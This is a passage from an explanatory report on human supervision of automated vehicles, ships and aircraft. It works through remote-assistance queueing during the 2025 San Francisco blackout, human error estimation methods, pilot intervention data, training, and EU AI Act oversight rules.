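Now suppose something goes wrong in one city and 1,000 of the cars each send ten requests an hour. The other 2,000 cars send 2,000 in total, which brings the hourly total to 12,000. Answering them all would take 100 agents. Seventy agents can answer at most 8,400, so at least 3,600 requests an hour go unanswered.

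At first the queue grows by 60 requests a minute. Because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests, the queue levels off, on these assumptions, with roughly 500 cars stopped at any moment, each for between three and four minutes. Only a third of the fleet had a problem, but every car shares the same agents, so cars in other cities wait just as long.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state. SFMTA gave the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two documents give this sequence of events.

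| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help at dark lights rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
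| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a March hearing held by San Francisco's legislators.

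The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Stopped Waymos blocked public transport in seven incidents and held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. These numbers are probably low because city staff were too busy to record everything. The city also acknowledged that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

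Emergency dispatchers also faced a queue on Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. When a Waymo blocked a fire crew near Grant Avenue, the dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first messaged companies to avoid the area. That evening 911 operators were also handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

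### Competing explanations

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in a spike that created a backlog.

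Some early critics suspected the mobile network instead. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone service. A car without a connection cannot get help, but Waymo said that requests piled up, which suggests that most of them got through.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which is consistent with his view.

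In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that Waymo might also have handled its queue of requests badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a line and an agent answers the last one first, none of them moves, and the answer may be out of date by the time the road clears. Software that treats each car as a separate case cannot put the requests in a useful order.

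A rough calculation gives Smith's suspicion some support. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken 58 hours. Seventy agents could do that in 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over a whole day. So the answers must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer agents were free, or cars stuck in the jam sent many more requests, or the system assigned the requests poorly. Waymo has not published the figures needed to settle this. At the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published approximate totals for both two weeks earlier.

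Smith also questioned whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help belongs in Level 4. Such a car has not reached a minimal risk condition, and he argued that Level 3 might be the better label if the car stops where a human driver would not.

### When requests come together

Erlang's formula assumes that cars send requests independently. That assumption failed during the power cut, when hundreds of cars met the same problem in the same hour. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) modeled requests that arrive in batches. Their main example is a single car whose software simulates many possible futures and sends each to a different person, but they note that bursts of requests from several vehicles would have a similar effect.

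They compare such a queue to a reservoir. Each batch raises the level suddenly, like a storm, and the agents drain it at a limited rate. Whether the dam overflows depends on the size of the storms, so an engineer cannot predict it from the average rainfall.

If the same 3,000 requests an hour arrive in batches of 200, one every four minutes, the work still occupies 25 agents on average. When a batch arrives, 70 agents take the first 70 requests, the next 70 requests wait 30 seconds, and the last 60 wait a minute. So 65% of requests wait, whereas almost none did when they arrived at random.

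Daw and colleagues distinguish two measures of whether there are enough staff. One is the chance that all the agents are busy at a given moment, which is 25% in this example because they are all busy for one minute in every four. The other is the chance that a new batch will not fit into the free capacity, which here is 100%. A company that checks only how busy its agents are could miss the staff shortage.

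Even so, Daw and colleagues calculated that remote centres need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would. Their result supports sharing agents among cars, as long as the company plans for the batches.

A fault inside the fleet can also cause a batch. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, and some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). Extra agents would have helped little if the cars could not act on their advice.

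### What a queue leaves out

The arithmetic so far uses a fixed 30 seconds per request, whatever happened before. But agents have to work out where the car is, what it is trying to do and what has changed since the picture was taken. Olsen and Goodrich argue that this mental effort usually outweighs the time spent on the controls, and that it grows as a person handles more robots, because there is more to remember about each. A surge in requests may therefore raise the service time as well as the arrival rate. If the average request in the surge takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the work needs 150 agents instead of 100.

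A simple queue also serves requests in order of arrival. A car in front of an ambulance should be helped before one waiting at an empty junction, but the system can only put it first if it has some sign that the request is urgent. The dispatchers in San Francisco had this information but could not pass it on while they were on hold. Waymo later told the city's legislators that it had created a triage system and given its hotline staff more training. Separate staff for the hotline would be a sensible addition, since Waymo acknowledged that the surge had delayed answers there too.

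On a quiet day, an agent with a 36% workload gets a pause after most requests. Fatigue matters more during a surge, when another request is always waiting.

Long emergencies outlast shifts, so agents also have to hand over to one another. There is little to pass on after an ordinary request, but in a power cut the outgoing staff know which streets are blocked and which cars have already been given bad advice. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process before they took charge of it. A remote centre could give incoming staff similar preparation by overlapping shifts and keeping a shared map of the problems, though it would have to pay two people for the same half-hour.

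### Ships and drones

Experiments with other machines suggest that people reach their limit well before they are busy all the time. In 2007 the engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 to manage at once. People with 16 performed markedly worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops when people are busy for more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, 70 remote agents could handle 5,880 short requests an hour instead of 8,400.

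In practice, fan-out ranges from less than one, for robots that need two or three operators each, to between 12 and 16 in the missile experiment. Researchers have found that the usual formulas overestimate fan-out. A robot may be able to work alone for ten minutes, but an operator who believes it can manage only five will check on it twice as often.

Ships are slower than missiles, so their operators have more time, but each ship takes longer to understand. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, planned for one person on shore to monitor up to six ships in quiet conditions. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, considers an alarm from a ship that this person has not looked at for some time. He proposes a screen that opens automatically and shows the few facts the operator needs, the software's plan, and a countdown to when the ship will carry it out.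 The operator would make decisions with a horizon of one to ten minutes and leave shorter-term ones to the ship.

The timer is the most useful part of this proposal for other fleets. A Waymo at a dark junction waited in the road until somebody answered. Porathe's ship always has a plan, which it may already be carrying out, and it proceeds unless the operator objects. If the software has misdiagnosed the problem, the screen shows the wrong facts and the default plan is wrong too. Porathe had not tested the design with users.

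An emergency at sea may also be one that the supervisor's screens were not designed for. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, point out that if an autonomous ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, its engineers have overlooked or misunderstood the hazard. The supervisor on shore then faces a situation that the designers did not foresee and the training did not cover. A supervisor would struggle to solve it while watching five other ships, so a centre needs a way to pass those ships to a colleague at once.

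International rules for such centres are still developing. In 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one by 2030, in force from 2032. It intends to gather experience in between, which ought to include how many ships one person can handle. Aviation has been stricter. The US rules for small drones, Part 107, let a person fly only one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver.

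### Extra staff or fewer requests

In the surge calculated above, 100 agents would only just keep up, and keeping each agent busy no more than 70% of the time would take about 143. A normal day has enough work for only 25 of them. No company is likely to pay for that many, so the reserve would have to consist of trainers, managers and other staff who can log in when an alert sounds. They would be out of practice and take some minutes to arrive, by which time hundreds of cars could be waiting.

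As a fleet grows, its reserve of agents per car shrinks. If cars send requests independently, a fleet ten times as large needs only about eight times as many agents for the same service, because random peaks in one place offset lulls in another. For the 3,000 cars in the table, 35 agents kept the share of waiting requests to 4%. For 30,000 cars, about 280 would be enough. A company can therefore cut its staff per car without harming service on ordinary days. But if a third of the larger fleet meets the same problem at once, the work needs 1,000 agents, and the cuts have left fewer agents per car to do it. Waymo already had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

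Reducing the number of requests is more effective. If the 1,000 troubled cars sent five an hour instead of ten, the work would require 58 agents instead of 100, and the existing staff could handle it. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, reached a similar conclusion about cars joining a motorway. In their model, a remote supervisor takes control only when a collision at the merge point becomes possible within a few seconds. If the automated cars already on the motorway adjust to let the new one in, the need for supervision falls by orders of magnitude. The need per car also falls as automated cars become more common, because more of the surrounding traffic cooperates. This is a mathematical result for single-lane roads, and San Francisco's junctions are much more complicated.

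When a company removes a human check, the software makes that decision alone. This is acceptable if the software was nearly always right and the agents were only confirming its decisions, as Waymo says was the case at dark traffic lights. Removing the check would be a poor choice for questions about school buses.

### One answer for the whole fleet

Hundreds of cars in San Francisco needed the same information, that the power was out. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests for remote assistance. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Its director of product management told the city's legislators that cars at dark lights in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December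 power outage*).

If this brought the 1,000 affected cars back to one request an hour, the surge would disappear. When many cars share a problem, answering them as a group is the best of these remedies because the work no longer grows with the size of the fleet.

A shared map entry also spreads mistakes. If an agent wrongly tells one car that a traffic light is out, one junction is endangered, but a wrong entry on the map reaches every car in the district. Power may return to some streets before others, or a police officer may be directing traffic. The entry should therefore report only the outage, while each car still checks its own junction and follows a working light or an officer. Since one entry replaces hundreds of answers, a company can easily have a second person confirm it and set it to expire after a short time.

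### Taking cars off the road

When neither staff nor software can keep up, the company has to withdraw cars. In the example, parking 360 of the 1,000 troubled cars would bring the work down to what 70 agents can do. Parking about 610 would leave each agent free 30% of the time.

The difficulty is timing. Waymo stopped offering rides at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked after that, and dispatchers were still calling the hotline two hours later. After service ends, a car still has to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking place, and it may send more requests on the way. Waymo sent its cars back in waves, which avoids filling the roads with returning vehicles. It would have been better to start when the first lights failed, by refusing new trips into the area and letting cars already there finish their rides and leave.

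The cars also need somewhere to go and enough charge to get there. Waymo's facilities lost power that afternoon. On 4 July 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). A withdrawal plan that depends on depots should include kerbside places where cars can park overnight without obstructing anyone.

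Early withdrawal also has drawbacks, because people without a car may depend on robotaxis to get home or to leave a dangerous area, and many alarms will turn out to be minor. A staged plan can limit the harm by closing a few streets first and the whole district only if the queue keeps growing.

### Ratios and response times

A California bill, SB 1246, would require specific ratios of remote operators to vehicles, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). A ratio is easy to check and would stop a company from cutting its staff to almost nothing. But the right number depends on how often the cars need help, which changes with every software update. One operator for 43 cars is more than enough if each car sends one request an hour, but far too few if a third of them send ten. A fixed ratio would also give companies little reason to reduce requests, because they would have to employ the same number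 of operators regardless.

Limits on response time address the harm more directly. California's new rules require a two-way link that answers first responders within 30 seconds, and they let emergency officials order companies to direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The 53-minute call in December would clearly have violated these rules. The California DMV will also collect data on immobilised vehicles, which would show before the next emergency whether a company's queue is getting longer.

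A company can meet a 30-second limit on ordinary days and still miss it in a blackout. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the fleet, and to make companies rehearse them with the city. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-author want robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. Such an exercise could test a remote centre with simulated requests from a thousand stranded cars and measure how long the fire department waits on the phone.

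## How much safety to expect from a human supervisor

A remote centre can answer every call within 30 seconds and still run an unsafe fleet if its staff give wrong answers. Designers therefore have to estimate how often a supervisor will fail, as they do for a brake or a sensor. A supervisor's failure rate is harder to estimate than a brake's, because supervisors tend to get worse at helping a system when it needs their help less often.

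### A claim that somebody can test

Nobody can check the claim that "a person will intervene" until the designer specifies five things.

| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The system has a problem | The car loses the lane markings at motorway roadworks |
| Cue | The driver will notice | A chime sounds and the steering wheel vibrates |
| Time available | Enough | Ten seconds before the first cone |
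| Action | Take control | Brake to the posted limit and follow the cones |
| Chance of failure | Low | At most 1 driver in 100 |

Researchers can stage this event in a driving simulator and count the failures. Filling in the table also shows where plans are missing. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues describe a small autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The plan relied on an operator who could step in from a remote control centre. At the start of 2021, the project had no such centre and had not settled who would operate the ferry or how they would intervene in an emergency. Hoem and colleagues recommend an envelope that assigns each situation either to a person or to the automation.

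Engineers can find the events by listing every point at which a person and a machine exchange information. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose drawing these exchanges as arrows on a diagram, asking how each could fail, and tracing the causes and effects. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who cannot understand it in time. After this happens a few times, the controller may ignore all the software's advice or follow it without understanding it. One possible cause is that the software is working with data at the edge of its design envelope, in which case a problem that starts in the machine looks like misuse or disuse by the controller.

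### The harm rate

The basic estimate is

H = λ × p

H is the harm rate, λ is the rate of events that need a person to intervene, and p is the human error probability, which is the chance that the person fails in such an event. Failing includes doing nothing, acting too late and doing the wrong thing.

Suppose a car needs help 100 times per million km and its supervisor fails 1% of the time. Harm then occurs once per million km. If engineers make the need for help ten times rarer, but the supervisor, now less alert and less practised, fails 5% of the time, harm occurs once every two million km, so the car is only twice as safe.

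| | Events per million km | Chance of failure | Harms per million km | Harms prevented per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| Better software, equally good supervisor | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Better software, worse supervisor | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Better software, much worse supervisor | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

The 5% is only an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect some increase. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have to intervene about every eight months in the original car and every six or seven years in the improved one. In the laboratory studies of road scenes that the NTSB cites, viewers also missed more hazards when hazards were rare. A company that reports only how seldom its software needs help therefore leaves out how often the human supervisor fails to provide it.

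The formula assumes that every failure causes harm and that the supervisor never causes harm by stepping in needlessly. If needless braking by the supervisor causes 0.2 collisions per million km, the total in the third row rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Estimating failure from tables

Nuclear engineers have estimated human error probabilities for decades. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. An analyst divides a task into steps that a person either completes or fails, and looks up a typical error probability for each step. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for performance shaping factors, such as stress or poor instructions, and combines them. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists THERP among methods for analysing human risks, and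 describes it as mainly useful for supplying numbers for a larger reliability calculation.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to diagnose a problem and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to carry out an action. The analyst multiplies these by values for eight factors. High stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis, for example, and a poor display multiplies it by ten. With both, the estimate is

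0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

or one failure in five. If the person also has barely enough time, SPAR-H multiplies by ten again, which would give an impossible probability of 2. For cases with three or more unfavourable factors it has a correction:

p = (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 199 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Here 200 is the product of the three multipliers. In SPAR-H, a missing or misleading display has a multiplier of 50, which alone raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1% to 50%. By this estimate, spending money on accurate, complete displays could prevent more failures than spending it on reducing operators' stress.

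These figures look more precise than they are. THERP's tables rely partly on expert judgement and describe control rooms with the dials and switches of the time, not a person watching a video feed from a stranded car. *G-SHARE* (2026), on the diagnosis of human errors, notes that existing methods still depend heavily on experts and take a lot of time. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) argues that existing methods model a single operator with one error probability and treat stress and workload as fixed multipliers, although both change and interact during an emergency.

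The tables are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. An analyst can be fairly confident that a clear display will lead to fewer errors than a misleading one, even without trusting the 50% figure.

### Trials and field records

A trial can measure p directly, but a small trial can't show that p is low. If none of n participants fails, p could still plausibly be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 1% would therefore take about 300 participants with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. If all 20 people in a trial succeed, p could still be almost 14%. With 10 events per million km, that could mean 1.4 harms per million km, which is worse than the original car in the table. A company could test the same 20 people 15 times each to get 300 results, but after the first test they would know what to expect.

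Field records describe real work, but they accumulate slowly. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA assessment by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites an estimate that when only one flight in 10 million has a fatal accident, a safety measure can take up to six years to show an effect in accident statistics. By then, airlines will have made thousands of other changes, so nobody can tell which one helped.

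Records of ordinary work are more plentiful, and they can show that people do a different task from the one the designer analysed. Holbrook and colleagues describe a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% of flights fully followed the published heights and route for their arrival. The pilots may have had good reasons, such as avoiding a storm. But a designer who estimates the chance of error in the published procedure is analysing a procedure that most crews don't follow exactly.

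### Controllability in cars

Carmakers use a coarser scale. Under ISO 26262, their international standard for hazards caused by electrical and electronic faults, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and its controllability, meaning how well the driver or other people nearby can avoid the harm.

| Class | Description | Share of people who can avoid harm |
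|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three grades together determine how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part, on a scale from A to D. For a fault that could kill someone in a situation cars are in most of the time, a C3 rating requires level D, the strictest. A C2 rating requires level C, and a C1 rating requires level B. An optimistic view of drivers therefore reduces the work the standard requires.

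The standard accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 people succeed as evidence for C2. Statistically, such a test shows only that at least 86% of people would succeed, which is below the 90% in the definition. Accepting this test is a reasonable compromise for a carmaker with hundreds of hazards to rate, but a C2 rating does not prove that nine drivers in ten will cope.

ISO 26262 also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, has been trained and obeys the law. These assumptions suit a steering fault in an ordinary car, because the driver is already holding the wheel. In a partly automated car, the same fault may occur while the driver is searching for a charging station on a screen. Engineers would get a more realistic rating by testing people who have just spent half an hour letting the car steer.

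### When the person and the machine fail together

In the harm-rate formula, p must be the chance that the person fails in the situations where the machine needs help, which are rarely average ones. Fog, glare and darkness make it harder for both cameras and people to see. Supervisors are also sleepier at night, and *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) advises employers to eliminate or reduce safety-critical work then.

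Suppose 90% of the events that need a person happen in clear weather, where supervisors fail 1% of the time, and 10% happen in fog, where they fail 30% of the time. The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

Fog would account for a tenth of the events but about three-quarters of the harm, so a company that tested its supervisors only in clear weather would underestimate the harm by a factor of almost four. In this case the company could gain more by keeping its cars out of fog than by retraining its supervisors.

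Adding a second person has the same problem. THERP has formulas for how much one person's error raises the chance of another's. The next table applies them to two people who would each fail 1% of the time when working alone.

| How closely their errors are linked | Chance that the second fails if the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weakly | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
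| Moderately | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| Strongly | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Completely | 100% | 1 in 100 |

If the second person's errors are strongly linked to the first's, the second person only halves the risk, although the designer may have claimed a hundredfold reduction on paper. The strength of the link is a matter of judgement, but an analyst can look for specific sources, such as a shared screen or a junior colleague who won't contradict a senior one. The same applies when a person checks a machine. On the Royal Majesty, the officers took their hourly positions from the receiver they were supposed to be checking, so their check depended entirely on it.

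### What accident records leave out

So far p has been the chance of failure, and accident reports contain many failures. Writers on aviation often state that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. In 2016, Uber called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and concluded that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

The 80% figure describes only flights that ended in an accident. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the crew must handle an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights and usually recovers smoothly. They took this from the FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, a 2013 study by a working group of regulators and industry, whose sources included trained observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) applied the 80% and 20% figures to ten years of jet flights worldwide. They estimated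 that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. Holbrook (2024) reports the same ratio in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*.

It is possible to work backwards from that ratio. If 20% of flights involve an intervention and 80% of accidents involve pilot error, then

157,000 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 628,000

so the data contain about one accident per 628,000 flights. The ratio is large mainly because accidents are so rare.

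Pilots handled 157,000 malfunctions for each accident they contributed to, but not every intervention prevented an accident. Many of the malfunctions were probably minor, and automation could have handled some of the others. But even if only one intervention in 1,000 prevented an accident, pilots would have prevented 157 accidents for each one they contributed to. Someone who wants to remove pilots has to show that the replacement would prevent those accidents too, and accident records can't show this because they don't include prevented accidents.

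The rescues go unrecorded partly because, as Holbrook and colleagues found, crews saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job and so had little reason to report it. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* describes how a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, has since analysed video of simulator sessions to identify what pilots do well.

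This evidence is about two trained pilots in a cockpit and does not transfer easily to other supervisors. A car owner, for example, has neither a pilot's training nor a colleague to catch mistakes. Hoem and colleagues report that large US drones flown from the ground had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for crewed aircraft. Less mature technology explains part of the gap, but the leading causes included badly designed ground stations like the one at Nogales.

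### A human backup or a machine that copes alone

The best argument for a human backup is that people can handle events nobody planned for. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds near New York. The crew ditched it in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. No designer had prepared a procedure for that particular flight, and the pilots took about two minutes to decide what to do, according to Johnsen and Park.

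Johnsen and Park treat two minutes as an exceptional minimum for a decision in an unstructured emergency, and suggest allowing up to ten. The ten minutes come from an industrial guideline that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. The guideline limits workload, so it is weak evidence about how fast people can think. Johnsen and Park are estimating how long people need to understand a situation and act correctly, not just to touch the controls as in the driving studies. They accept that driving is more structured and may take less time.

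People who need two minutes to respond can't help in a four-second emergency, and they get less practice as the software improves. These are reasons to build machines that can reach a safe state unaided. But removing the supervisor does not remove human error. *InSight-R* (2025) points out that people would still design, configure and maintain proposed unmanned nuclear plants, and intervene in them remotely.

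Designers can also combine a human driver with an automatic stop. Under the UN rules for Level 3 cars, the car first asks the driver to take over, then stops if nobody responds. For the earlier car with 10 events per million km, suppose the driver fails to respond 4% of the time and does the wrong thing 1% of the time, and the automatic stop fails 2% of the time.

| Design | Calculation | Harms per million km |
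|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 10 × (4% + 1%) | 0.5 |
| Automatic stop only | 10 × 2% | 0.2 |
| Driver first, then automatic stop | 10 × (1% + 4% × 2%) | 0.11 |

The combination does best here, but over 90% of its remaining harm comes from drivers who do the wrong thing, because the automatic stop helps only when the driver does nothing. If wrong actions rose from 1% to 2%, with the total still at 5%, the combined design would be slightly worse than leaving the driver out. Asking a person first therefore makes sense when the person is less likely to make matters worse than the machine is to fail. This is often true of a remote agent advising a car that has already stopped, but probably not of a startled driver with three seconds to act.

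The comparison changes when the machine has no safe state to reach. An airliner without engines has to land somewhere, so its designers cannot replace the crew with an automatic stop. A system that replaced the crew would need to choose a landing place at least as well as they do.

### Practice and surprise

If better automation raises p, training might bring it back down. Airline pilots get little manual practice in normal operations. An audit by the US transport department's inspector general, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, cites an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time. Meanwhile, the FAA's working group concluded that pilots needed more knowledge and skill than before, because they must manage the automated systems and still be able to fly without them.

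In a 2014 study of which skills fade, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge's worry about declining manual skill may therefore be less urgent than her worry about forgotten knowledge, at least for pilots who once flew by hand a great deal. The results also suggest that hand-flying with the map display on gives pilots little practice in the skills they are more likely to lose.

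Predictable drills can give a false impression of competence. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they had to practise regularly, including an aerodynamic stall. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in their usual form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot when the emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned the responses but had little practice at recognising when to use them. In an experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who trained with varied and unpredictable faults coped better with a new surprise than pilots who had practised the same responses in a predictable order. Both studies were small, and neither measured accidents.

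Drivers take over faster with practice, but the experiments usually repeat the takeovers within one session, so they don't show how much of the gain remains six months later.

Remote centres could run surprise drills cheaply. Airport security already runs similar drills by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A robotaxi company could mix recorded school bus clips into its agents' ordinary requests when no car is waiting. After 300 clips, it would know roughly whether its agents' error rate is above or below 1%. The agents would also see more flashing stop arms than they do in requests from real traffic.

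Surprise drills are much harder to run in moving cars, because a staged emergency can cause a real one. Drills can also teach people to expect false alarms. Someone who hears an alarm for a drill every month and for a real fault every five years will hear 60 false alarms for each real one. Every drill has to require the full response, or people will learn to wait and see whether the alarm is real.

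### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not set a failure rate. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build it into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system.

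Human supervisors must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works, and the choice between them matters for each of the five abilities.

| What people must be able to do | What a checklist could confirm | What an experiment could measure |
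|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | The manual lists the limits | How many planted faults people notice |
| Remain aware of overreliance | The training covers it | How often people accept a planted wrong answer |
| Interpret the output correctly | A guide exists | How often people misread the display |
| Decide not to use the output, or override it | An override exists | How often people override it when they should, and when they shouldn't |
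| Stop the system in a safe state | A stop button exists | How long people take, and where the machine ends up |

The second requirement is the weakest, because people can be aware of overreliance and still fall into it. A company could also satisfy a checklist for this requirement with one training slide.

Article 14 also applies less directly to vehicles than its wording suggests. The AI Act places cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment in a separate group of products with their own safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to this group, to which the European Union added machinery when it amended the Act in 2026. Lawmakers are supposed to write equivalent requirements into the separate laws in due course, and those for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 will apply directly to products such as AI-based medical devices that need outside assessment, and to certain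 uses the Act lists, including safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply.

The amendment also postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

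One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies therefore have no official standard yet for how good a human overseer must be.

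### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, where people wanted humans rather than software to make and answer for decisions to use force. Researchers later applied the idea to cars and ships. Johnsen and Park define it as the ability of a system, including its people and organisation, "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents", within the limits of human abilities. They consider it more useful than the AI Act's "human oversight" because it makes the design and the organisation responsible for keeping people in control.

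Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher, gives a more practical account of control in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. She writes that control requires authority, awareness of the situation, time and a real ability to intervene, and is "not just a symbolic emergency button". A designer can check each requirement separately. The Tempe operator had the authority and enough time to brake, but she lacked awareness because she was not watching the road. The Air France copilots had authority, working controls and enough time to recover, but did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The Austin agent had time and could have kept the car waiting, so the question to investigate is what the agent knew.

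As a design requirement, "meaningful human control" still needs to specify an event, a cue, a time, an action and a failure rate. Otherwise, a company can declare its control meaningful without testing it. Johnsen and Park partly fill this gap with questions for designers and investigators, such as whether anyone has analysed the safety-critical tasks or tested the system with users under unusual conditions. They plan to add their recommendations to CRIOP, an established method for checking control rooms.

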